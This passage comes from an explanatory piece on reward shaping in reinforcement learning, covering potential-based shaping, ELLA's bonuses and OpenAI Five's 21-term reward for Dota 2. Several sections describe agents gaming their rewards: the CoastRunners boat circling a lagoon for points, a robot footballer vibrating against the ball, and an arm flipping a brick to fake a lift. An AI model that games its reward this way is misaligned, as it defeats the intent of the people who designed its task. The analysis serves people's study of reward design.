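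Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero, without changing the reward. In their experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was useful, and the agent still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. Bahrpeyma also concludes that arbitrary advice has to act on the choice of actions and not on the reward.

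### How much faster agents learn

Policy invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by steering exploration away from the useful states.

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) built shaped rewards into an algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states. They proved that particular choices of shaping reduce the algorithm's sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs before it performs well, and their experiments supported this result. The proof applies only to their algorithm and doesn't show that adding a potential to any other algorithm will help.

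On a more realistic task, potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed by controlling its ten leg joints. They used three common shaping terms, which rewarded the robot for keeping its body upright, its height at 0.6 metres, and its legs symmetrical. One group of policies received these as ordinary rewards at every step. A second group received them as potentials, so that only changes in posture earned reward, and a third group had no shaping.

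The potentials made learning only marginally faster, but the choice of weights mattered much less. With ordinary shaping, a large weight on staying upright makes it worthwhile for a robot to run badly if that keeps its body straight. In potential form, the robot gets almost no reward for staying upright after the first moment, however large the weight. Designers who spend much of their time adjusting weights may value this more than faster training.

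Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why even an excellent potential can fail to help. Suppose all of an agent's estimates start at the same value, Q₀. The first time it tries an action, it compares r + F + γQ₀ with Q₀, so its estimate rises only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

An agent learns quickly if good steps pass this test and bad steps fail it. Whether they do depends on the potential, the starting estimates, and the base reward for an ordinary step.

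They demonstrated this in a 25 by 25 grid, using the ideal potential, V*. With this potential, a good step has a total reward of 0 and a bad one slightly less. When all value estimates started at −1, both looked better than expected, so the agent repeated whatever it had happened to try first. When the estimates started at 1, both looked worse than expected, so the agent had to try every action many times. Neither agent had learned the task after 100,000 steps, whereas an agent whose estimates started at 0 learned it quickly.

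Designers can correct the mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This changes the reward for each step between non-final states by a fixed amount and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In further grid tests with a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each estimate, only the matching constant let the agent learn the task within 250,000 steps.

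The same adjustment helped a neural network learn Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car receives a reward of −1 on every step. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential, and the network learned best with a constant that raised each step's reward by 1, cancelling the −1.

But a large constant can cause problems when an episode ends, because the final potential still has to be zero. In a grid where each step gave a reward of -1, the matching constant made all the other potentials strongly negative. Ending an episode anywhere then gave a large positive reward, even if it ended because time ran out. Although the optimal policy was the same for all the agents, some learned the task very quickly while others kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time.

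Discounting also causes a problem when each step makes little progress. If the corridor is lengthened to 200 cells and the potential rises by 0.005 per cell, a step forward from the cell with potential 0.9 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9 ≈ −0.004, and a step back earns about −0.014. Forward is still better, but an agent whose estimates start at zero receives a penalty for moving the right way. Müller and Kudenko show that continuous potentials always produce some rewards with the wrong sign, and suggest exponentially growing potentials to reduce the problem.

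### Limits of the guarantee

Policy invariance means that shaping preserves whatever policy is optimal for the base reward. If the base reward is wrong, as it was for the rubbish-collecting robot, a good potential may help the agent find the unwanted behaviour sooner.

The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Devlin and Kudenko explain that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent could do better by changing its policy alone. A task can have several of these equilibria, some much better than others, and shaping can change which one the agents reach.

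The discount factor in the shaping term also has to match the agent's own. Jeon and colleagues deliberately broke this rule. They found training unstable with the discount in the shaping term, so they set γ to 1 there while the learning algorithm kept 0.99. Training became faster and more stable, at the price of policy invariance. With this mismatch, the shaping terms add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

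The second part is an ordinary reward for being in states with high potential, at 1% of its full weight when γ is 0.99. This is often too small to matter, but it grows with the potential. In the ten-step corridor, if the potential is 0.2 times the cell number, still with 0 at the goal, and the shaping term omits γ, walking to the goal returns about 1.00, while walking to cell 9 and pacing there returns about 1.64. With the correct formula, doubling the potential would not have changed the best policy.

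The standard guarantee does not directly apply when the potential is learned at the same time as the policy. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how much text a language model has still to write. It suggests using the predictions as a potential, though it does not test this in reinforcement learning, and recommends freezing the predictor first because of the limit on the guarantee. This is more cautious than Devlin and Kudenko's result, which allows the potential to change if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one used when it arrived. Even then, each change makes the agent's earlier estimates wrong, and it has to keep correcting them.

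Finally, even when shaping preserves the optimal policy, the agent may never find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this in 160 training runs on small grids. The agent had to cross a wall or a strip of lava through a single gap, and could see only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. They compared two potentials, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest open path. They trained the agent with PPO, a common method that changes the policy in small steps.

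In the lava task, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents without shaping, although the weakest comparison was only just statistically significant. Agents with the straight-line potential did no better than those without shaping. Putting a misleading distance into potential form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the shaping still rewards the agent for moving toward the wall. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried rewarding progress without penalizing steps back, and none of the 20 agents trained that way learned the task.

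The straight-line potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials were −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal. Falling into lava ends the episode, so the potential there also has to be 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned about 0.5 in shaping, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping terms add up to the same total over an episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only reaching the goal gives a base reward, so dying is never optimal, but an agent that has just started training has not yet learned this.

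Negative potentials also reward an agent for standing still. Each idle step at the start position earns 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01. The discounted sum of these rewards never exceeds what an agent earns by walking to the goal. The undiscounted sum reaches 3.24 by the time limit of 324 steps, while a successful 20-step episode earns about 2.0 from shaping and the goal together. The idle agent would therefore score higher on a plot of undiscounted training reward.

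In the wall task with the smaller view, some agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned to reach the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the shaping reward for standing still was the cause, so they added 1 to the potential, which turned that reward into a small penalty. Some agents still got stuck, so the reward for standing still cannot alone explain the loops.

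## Rewards for known attributes: a boat race and a block-stacking arm

Progress terms need some measure of how far the agent has to go. Designers often lack such a measure but know a feature that successful runs share. For example, a footballer who scores has touched the ball, and an arm that stacks a brick has picked it up first. A known-attribute term rewards the agent for that feature in the hope that success will follow. Some of the many small rewards used to train OpenAI's Dota 2 team follow this reasoning, as do rewards for style and tool use in language models.

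Let S mean that a run succeeds and X that it has the feature. The designers know that P(X | S), the probability that a successful run has the feature, is high. But the bonus only leads to success if P(S | X), the probability that a run with the feature succeeds, is high too. Bayes' theorem relates the two:

P(S | X) = P(X | S) · P(S) / P(X)

Suppose an untrained football agent plays 1,000 episodes, touches the ball in 200 of them and scores in 10. It touches the ball in every episode where it scores, so P(X | S) is 1, but P(S | X) is 10/200, or 5%.

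If training teaches the agent to touch the ball in every episode but it still scores in only 1% of them, P(S | X), the probability of scoring given a touch, falls from 5% to 1%. To keep it at 5%, the agent would have to score five times as often, and a bonus for touching the ball doesn't make it do that.

Even a high P(S | X) at the start gives little protection. Suppose the designers watch skilled players and find that 80% of those who get the ball in front of the goal then score. Those players went there to score. An agent that earns a bonus for being there may learn to stay there, because training favours the easiest behaviour that earns the bonus, and scoring takes extra skill.

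*Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides on Ng and colleagues' theorem, describes this failure in a robot footballer. Its designers add a reward for getting the ball, and the robot "vibrates" against it, touching it continually and never trying to score. As with pacing in the corridor, even a small bonus can outweigh the reward for completing the task if the agent can keep collecting it. Ng and colleagues attributed well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to terms that are not potential-based.

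### CoastRunners

The best-known example of this kind comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

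The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle and timed its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could achieve by completing the course normally.

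The agent trained only on the game's own score, and OpenAI added no shaping term. The points acted as shaping only in relation to OpenAI's goal, which was for the boat to finish the race. A good run around the course includes hitting targets, so the points stood in for progress. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, therefore call them a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

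Usually the agent trains on R + F, and designers can repair the reward by removing F or putting it into potential form. In the boat race, R, the reward for finishing, was missing. If OpenAI had put the points into potential form without adding a reward for finishing, every policy would have had the same return, and the agent would have had no reason to prefer racing to circling.

OpenAI's assumption was reasonable for human players, who usually try to finish a race, so a high score is decent evidence that they raced well. The agent had no such tendency, and an automatic benchmark that recorded only its score would have listed it as better than human.

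OpenAI suggested three remedies but did not report testing them on the game. The agent could learn from recordings of people, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. People could also rate its episodes, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and learn that the goal of a racing game is usually to finish. But OpenAI warned that an agent trained on many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes are higher.

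### The Lego arm

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) deliberately added shaping terms when training a simulated robot arm with six joints and three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They judged that random movements were very unlikely to produce a grasp followed by a stack, so they defined rewards for the intermediate stages.

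| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Fingers approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, depending on distance |
| Held brick approaching its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5, depending on distance |

The first two rows are rewards for known attributes, and the last two are rewards for the arm being closer to where it has to go. The arm evidently received these amounts on every step, not just once, because Popov and colleagues treat a return above 100 as a sign of robust stacking.

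The researchers compared four combinations of rewards, starting with both bricks on the table. With a reward only for stacking, the arm did not learn the task. When they added a reward for grasping, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. With a further reward for reaching the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but never got beyond grasping. It learned to stack only when the distance terms were also included. Without those terms, an arm holding the brick received 0.25 wherever it moved the brick, so the reward did not indicate which way to go next.

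Popov and colleagues report that their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They don't say which of their training set-ups produced these policies. Learning the full task took fewer than 10 million steps, which they estimated would take less than 10 hours on 16 real robots.

The researchers ran into three failures while designing the rewards. In one, the arm learned to hold the brick in a way that made stacking difficult or impossible. The rewards for reaching and grasping did not depend on whether the grip would be useful later.

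In another, the arm kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain and discounting is negligible. Holding the brick earns 25. If an attempt at stacking interrupts the reward for 10 steps, success earns 90 over the remaining 90 steps, while failure earns nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time, and an arm that has never practised stacking may well succeed less often. As with the clumsy arm and its cup, the intended behaviour scores highest, but the agent gets stuck before learning it.

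The distance term for the held brick raises the success rate the arm needs before letting go is worthwhile. An arm that holds the brick right at its destination earns almost 0.5 per step, so under the same assumptions it needs to succeed about 56% of the time. But an attempt from there is also much more likely to succeed, because the brick is already in the right place.

In the third and most famous failure, the arm turned the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Popov and colleagues had assumed that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. In Krakovna and colleagues' account, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. Turning the brick over moves that face to the top without lifting the brick.

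Krakovna and colleagues explain that a fuller reward would have to check that the top face of the brick is above its bottom face, and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick. They note that designers can easily miss one of these conditions. Each seems too obvious to mention, because a person who imagines a raised brick imagines it the right way up.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to rely less on shaping. They started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, which improved the results for every reward function except the one that rewarded only stacking. When they started episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, the reward for stacking was enough by itself, and all their agents learned the task within a million steps. This second method resembles the reverse curriculum for the ring and the key, except that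 it needs a demonstrator.

### Paying once, in order, or for a difference

Designers who keep a known-attribute term can change when the agent receives it. In the footballer example, suppose a goal is worth 1, touching the ball earns a bonus of 0.1, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and there is no discounting. The table compares three policies under four versions of the bonus. The third version adds 0.1 when the agent gains contact with the ball and subtracts 0.1 when it loses contact. The fourth gives the bonus for the first touch and takes it back if the agent scores.

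| Policy | Every touch | First touch only | Contact gained or lost | First touch, taken back on scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after three touches | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Touch the ball 50 times | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stay away from the ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest fix is to give the reward only once. *Kick-motion Training with DQN in AI Soccer Environment* (2022) achieves much the same thing with a penalty. Its robot loses 0.1 on every step until it first touches the ball, and nothing from this term afterwards. Over a 40-step episode, a robot that never reaches the ball loses about 4, while one that reaches it after ten steps loses about 1. The penalty encourages the robot to reach the ball quickly without rewarding repeated touches.

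A one-time bonus can still change the best policy. Suppose a goal with a reward of 1 is ten steps to the right and an object with a one-time bonus is ten steps to the left. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal gives a return of 0.91. Fetching the bonus first delays the goal until step 30, which reduces its discounted reward to 0.75. The detour is still better if the bonus is above about 0.18. The state also needs to record whether the agent has already collected the bonus, since otherwise the same state will sometimes give the bonus and sometimes not.

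Designers can also require the agent to earn rewards in a set order. In CoastRunners, they could number the targets along the course and reward the boat for each one only after it has hit the one before. The boat could then collect at most three rewards in the lagoon. This works well if the order is part of the task, as in the grid where Ng and colleagues had the agent collect numbered flags. If it isn't, the designers may rule out a shortcut they hadn't thought of.

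Rewarding changes in potential is potential-based shaping, so the penalty for losing contact with the ball cancels the reward for gaining it. But the footballer has to lose contact with the ball to shoot, so it is penalized for an action the designers want. They can avoid this by giving a potential of 0.1 to every state in which the footballer has already touched the ball during the episode. The footballer then keeps the 0.1 until the episode ends, when the potential returns to zero and it loses the bonus whether or not it scored.

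Other football projects control the size of the rewards. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a goal a weight of 1,000 and speed towards the ball a weight of 0.05. If speed is in metres per second, a robot moving towards the ball at 1 metre per second would need 20,000 steps to accumulate as much reward as one goal, before discounting. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) rewards the speed of the ball towards the goal but caps the reward at 6.0, so that the robot cannot exploit it with excessively fast shots. The robot also receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the ball is in its camera's view. It would receive this reward even if it stood still and watched the ball, so the rewards for kicking have to outweigh it.

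### ELLA: taking the bonus back on success

The last version in the table comes from *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021). *ELLA* uses BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent receives an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the green key" and earns a reward only for completing it. The method adds a bonus when the agent completes simpler instructions on the way, such as "go to the red ball".

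One neural network, trained beforehand on examples, recognises when the agent has completed a simple instruction. A second network learns during training which simple instructions are relevant to which tasks. To get data for the second network, the program compares successful runs of the same task and keeps the simple instructions that the agent completed in all of them. If there are none, it uses those completed in the latest run. This is a search for features that are always present when the agent succeeds, P(X | S) = 1, which is also how human designers choose known attributes.

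Because P(S | X) may still be low, the method limits what the agent can gain from these features. Each relevant instruction pays a bonus λ only once per episode. If the agent completes the whole task on step N, the program changes the reward for that step from r_N to

r′_N = r_N − λ · Σ γ^(t − N)

where the sum runs over the steps t on which the agent received a bonus. The exponents are negative or zero, so the program takes back more than it paid for any earlier bonus. This is necessary because the deduction comes later and discounting shrinks it. Suppose λ is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the agent receives bonuses on steps 5 and 12 before succeeding on step 20 for a reward of 1. The deduction is 0.1 × (0.99⁻¹⁵ + 0.99⁻⁸) ≈ 0.22, and the final reward is about 0.78. The total discounted return is then exactly what it would have been without bonuses.

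The agent keeps its bonuses when an episode fails. Mirchandani and colleagues could have taken the bonuses back in this case too, as the potential for the footballer did, and the optimal policy would still have been safe. They chose not to because every failed run would then have a return of zero, however much of the task the agent had completed, which could slow learning.

This makes the size of λ important. With three bonuses of 0.5 and a task reward of 1, an agent that collects them and fails earns 1.5, while one that goes on to succeed earns 1. It would learn to stop just before finishing, like the arm that would not let go of its brick. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore require

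λ < γ^H · r_H / n

where H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the reward for succeeding on the very last step, and n is the number of simple instructions. Even a failed run that collects every bonus then earns less than the slowest possible success.

The limit can be very strict. In one task, H was 128, n was 36, and the reward for success ranged from nearly 20 for a fast run to 2 for one that used every step. With γ = 0.99, λ has to be below about 0.015. Designers who know more about the task can use a larger bonus. If they knew that the best policy never needed more than 40 steps and that at most five bonuses were available in any episode, the limit would rise to about 1.9.

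Mirchandani and colleagues prove that a small enough λ leaves the optimal policy unchanged in states from which the agent can still complete the task. Successful runs keep their original returns, so a fast success still earns a higher return than a slow one. Once success is impossible, the base reward is zero whatever the agent does, and the agent may keep collecting bonuses.

The bonuses do change the ranking of less successful policies, which is how they help early in training. The proof also assumes the agent can always complete the task, so it doesn't cover tasks that depend on luck. Suppose the only way to earn a reward of 1 is a risky move that works one time in ten and otherwise ends the episode. If γ is slightly below 1, the best policy is to try the move immediately, for a return of about 0.1. But an agent that first collects bonuses worth 0.5 keeps them the nine times in ten that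 the move fails. Its return with shaping is about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so it learns to delay the move, even though λ is within the limit.

In their experiments, the method sped up learning in four of six tasks. In one of these, the agent had to find a key of the right colour before it could open a door. Without shaping, it rarely got past this step by chance, but the bonus for picking up keys led it to do so. The bonuses made no difference in a fifth task, which was hardly harder than the simple instructions. In the sixth, which had over 1.5 million possible instructions, the gain was marginal because the agent seldom received the same instruction twice and the program could not identify the features its successes shared. Mirchandani and colleagues trained only three agents per method on each task.

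The method must also accurately recognize the features it rewards. Mirchandani and colleagues used 15,000 completed examples of each type of simple instruction, but found that 2,000 worked equally well. With 500, the agent learned less well, and with 100, the network was right only 66% of the time and training failed.

The limit on λ assumes that the task's own reward is sparse and that there are no other shaping terms. Mirchandani and colleagues added a second bonus, for actions that changed the agent's surroundings, and had to set the weights by trial and error. On the task with 1.5 million instructions, the agent learned faster with both bonuses than with either alone, but the combination gave no significant advantage on the task with the locked door.

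## OpenAI Five: a Dota 2 team trained on many small rewards

Some systems trained on heavily shaped rewards do learn the task their designers intended. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions at the video game Dota 2, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five's reward function, which had 21 terms, only one of them for winning.

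In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character who gains experience and collects gold to buy items. Weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps march towards each base, and killing them is one source of gold. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 actions per hero. OpenAI Five played a slightly reduced version, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and fixed scripts handled some decisions, such as which items to buy.

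Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network trained with PPO for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions.

### The reward table

The table shows about half of the terms.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
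| Damaging the ancient | 5 × share of its health | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 either way | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Striking the last blow on a creep | −0.16 | That hero |

Members of the OpenAI team wrote the reward function at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game. They made minor changes when new versions of Dota 2 came out, but found that their initial choice of what to reward worked fairly well. According to OpenAI (2018), the terms are mostly figures that human players track to judge how well they are playing.

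The negative rewards for kills correct for double counting. A hero who kills an enemy also gains a lot of gold and experience, which have their own rewards in the table. The −0.6 reduces the total reward for a kill, which remains positive.

The health term gives more weight to health when a hero has little left. If x is the fraction of full health, the hero's score is 2 × [x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴]/2, and the reward is the change in that score. Falling from full health to half lowers the score by about 0.56, and falling from half to zero lowers it by about 1.44. A hero who is hurt and then heals completely gets a net reward of zero from this term, so a policy can't gain reward by repeating the cycle.

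Berner and colleagues based the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but note that the guarantee of policy invariance does not apply. It fails for the gold term, for example, because a hero earns reward for gaining gold but loses none when it spends or loses the gold. The reward that led the bicycle to go in circles was one-sided in the same way.

### Three adjustments

Before training on these rewards, the program subtracts the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. OpenAI's stated reason is that both teams could otherwise score highly by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. The risk is greater in self-play, because the same network controls both sides and could learn this behaviour from playing either one. The subtraction also means that a team loses reward when an enemy destroys one of its towers,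 so it has a reason to defend them without a separate reward for defence.

The program also multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the game began. Heroes become much more powerful as the game goes on, so a late fight produces far more gold and experience than an early one. Without the correction, training would concentrate on the end of the game and neglect the opening. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and about 0.1 after 45.

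The third adjustment, which OpenAI calls team spirit, controls how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the average across its team is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero gains 600 gold, worth 3.6, and its teammates gain nothing. At τ = 0, it keeps the whole 3.6. At τ = 0.3, it receives about 2.74 and each teammate about 0.22. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.72.

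With τ at 0, a hero would gain reward by taking gold that a teammate could use better. OpenAI Five eventually learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, which purely selfish heroes would have had no reason to allow. But full sharing makes early learning harder, because a hero receives reward for things it had no part in. OpenAI therefore raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In smaller experiments, learning was fastest at the very beginning with τ = 0, but τ = 0.5 soon overtook it.

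### How much gold is worth a win

A win gives every hero a reward of 5. At the start of a game, this equals the reward each hero would get for collecting 5/0.006 ≈ 833 gold or 5/0.002 = 2,500 experience. Heroes can collect these amounts many times over in a long game. The equivalent amounts grow as the game goes on, because the time factor shrinks the rewards for gold and experience but not the reward for winning.

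| Minute | Time factor | Gold per hero equal to a win | Experience per hero equal to a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 833 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 2,315 | 6,944 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 8,300 | 24,900 |

Suppose all ten heroes collect 400 gold a minute early in the game. Without the subtraction, each would earn a reward of 2.4 a minute, so about two minutes of collecting gold would earn as much reward as a win. The teams would have good reason to leave both ancients standing, much as the boat in CoastRunners stayed in its lagoon. With the subtraction, each hero earns 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so evenly matched teams gain nothing by prolonging the game.

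A team that is far ahead still collects more reward than its opponents, so delaying its win can increase its discounted return. Suppose it has almost destroyed the enemy ancient at minute 30, and destroying it completely would earn only the reward for winning. Berner and colleagues express the discount factor γ as a horizon, which is the length of one step divided by 1 − γ. At OpenAI Five's longest horizon, 14 minutes, delaying the win by a minute reduces its present value by about 7%, or 0.34. The team makes up for this loss if each hero gains about 270 more gold in that minute than the enemy heroes do. At minute 45, each hero would need to gain about 580 more. With the three-minute horizon that OpenAI used earlier in training, each would need to gain about 1,100 more at minute 30.

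These sums leave out experience, which makes waiting more attractive, and the chance that the enemy recovers, which makes it less attractive. Turning a win into a loss lowers the reward by 10, so a delay that raises the chance of losing by three percentage points lowers the expected reward by another 0.3. A dominant team could therefore gain a little reward by waiting in the middle of a game, but only if its lead was very safe. The time factor also limits the total, because a constant lead in income, even if kept up forever, is worth no more than 20 minutes of that lead at full value. Berner and colleagues do not report any such stalling. They say that early in training the team won in under 20 minutes when it got ahead.

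### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also ran a small-scale experiment in which the only reward was for winning or losing. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which an agent playing at random scores 0 and a difference of about 8.3 points means the stronger agent wins about 80% of games. The win-only team reached 155. A scripted program that could beat beginners scored a little over 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254.

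This surprised the researchers, although the win-only team needed far more experience than a shaped one to reach the same skill. It played worse early in the game but had learned to coordinate late-game fights. One would expect this if a single final reward gives clearer information about late actions than about early ones.

The two teams differed in horizon as well as reward, with a horizon of one hour for the win-only team and three minutes for the shaped team. With the shorter horizon, a win 45 minutes away would count for less than a millionth of its value, so a win-only team could hardly have learned how to play the opening from it. Shaping may have helped partly by allowing a short horizon, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the horizon from that of the reward.

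OpenAI had found much the same with an earlier agent for one-on-one games. A version trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly than the shaped agent and reached a TrueSkill of 70, roughly semi-professional level, while the best shaped agent reached 90. The shaped agent had also received a reward for "creep blocking", or walking in front of one's own creeps to slow them down. Later, an employee left a two-on-two model training while he was on holiday, and it learned creep blocking without that reward.

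Shaping was therefore not necessary for competent play, and at least one of the shaping terms was unnecessary given enough training. OpenAI did not report a full-scale run with only the win reward, so it is unknown whether a team trained that way could have beaten OG. Berner and colleagues considered the extra rewards important for successful training. The system took months to train even with them, so much slower training could have made the project infeasible.

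### Why the rewards did not ruin the team

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI Five as a success for reward shaping, then gives the boat race and the circling bicycle as examples of what can go wrong. There are several possible reasons why OpenAI Five avoided similar failures.

OpenAI Five's rewards were closely, but not perfectly, tied to winning. Gold and experience make heroes stronger, and a team has to get through the enemy's defences to reach the ancient. But at one stage all five heroes preferred to stay together in one lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fight whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by randomly assigning heroes to lanes during training and penalizing them for leaving, although a later experiment showed that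 this had made little difference.

While looking for a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The altered network won about 55% of its games against the original, but its shaped reward was about the same. Berner and colleagues think this is why training had never found the improvement.

Competition probably prevented larger failures. A Dota 2 team that ignores the enemy will lose its base, whereas nothing in CoastRunners stopped the boat from circling indefinitely. As the network improved, so did its opponents, which made neglecting defence more dangerous. Subtracting the enemy team's reward was equally important in principle, because an opponent doesn't restrain a policy if both teams can gain reward from a truce. However, Berner and colleagues report no run without the subtraction or with a passive opponent, so we can't tell from their experiments how much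 either contributed.

People also watched the agents closely. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, the one-on-one agent played human testers throughout its development, beating a weak player in early June 2017 and winning most games against a better one by the end of the month. OpenAI Five also regularly played human teams, and an automatic system rated it by its wins, so a policy that collected reward while losing would have stood out. Inspection led to the lane assignments, but the team doesn't seem to have revised the reward many times, and it stayed much as first written.

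The version of OpenAI Five that defeated amateur teams in 2018 had an unnoticed bug that gave a large penalty for reaching level 25. *Jsevillamol's Shortform* took this as weak evidence that small errors in a goal are less disastrous than many people fear, and suggested distorting reward functions on purpose to see when behaviour breaks down. The bug is a mild test, though, because an agent can't gain reward by triggering a penalty repeatedly, as it can with a misplaced bonus.

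OpenAI (2019) said the fundamental improvement the project had needed was scale. The final version had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, and OpenAI attributed its progress since two defeats at a 2018 tournament to eight times more training compute. Scale may explain how the team lost bad habits, such as its early preference for large group fights over gathering resources. But it can't explain why the reward didn't favor a policy that plays badly, because more training would have made the team better at finding such a policy.

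After OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it still won about 99% of the games when those are excluded. This is good evidence that its policy was strong at the real task of winning games, though it doesn't show why.

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) separates the effects of competition and dense reward more cleanly. Racing drones were trained with and without an opponent, and with either a dense reward for progress towards the next gate or a sparser one. The sparser reward gave 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and abrupt turns.

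Drones with the sparser reward and an opponent did best, especially on tracks where obstacles forced them to fly away from a gate before reaching it. Without an opponent, the same reward did not often beat the dense one. Drones with the dense reward still had trouble with obstacles when they were given an opponent and a bonus for overtaking. Competition can make a sparse reward easier to learn from, but it doesn't correct a progress term that rewards movement in the wrong direction. OpenAI Five probably needed well-chosen reward terms as well as an opponent.

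### Game-playing agents since 2025

Some newer agents do without hand-written shaping. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game in which two players expand their territory on a grid and try to capture each other's base. The agent received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent by Straka and Schmid, which used potential-based shaping and recordings of expert games, had only reached the top 25.

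The reward for winning was too rare to learn from at first, so the researchers started with the two bases only 2 to 6 cells apart, much as the robot arm had begun with its key almost in the lock. They moved the bases further apart each time the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that played at random.

Other researchers keep the dense reward but do not write it by hand. *ARMS* (2026) trains a network to give each agent in a team a reward at every step. The network learns by ranking whole episodes according to the sparse reward, so the designers do not have to choose how much reward a unit of gold earns.

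## Rewards for resembling a reference: motion clips, replays and expert steps

Some behaviour is easier to show than to describe. Few designers could list the attributes of a good backflip, but they can get a recording of one. A trajectory-similarity bonus rewards the agent for matching such a recording. The designers still have to decide which features to compare and how much error to tolerate, and an agent can score well on the comparison without learning the skill.

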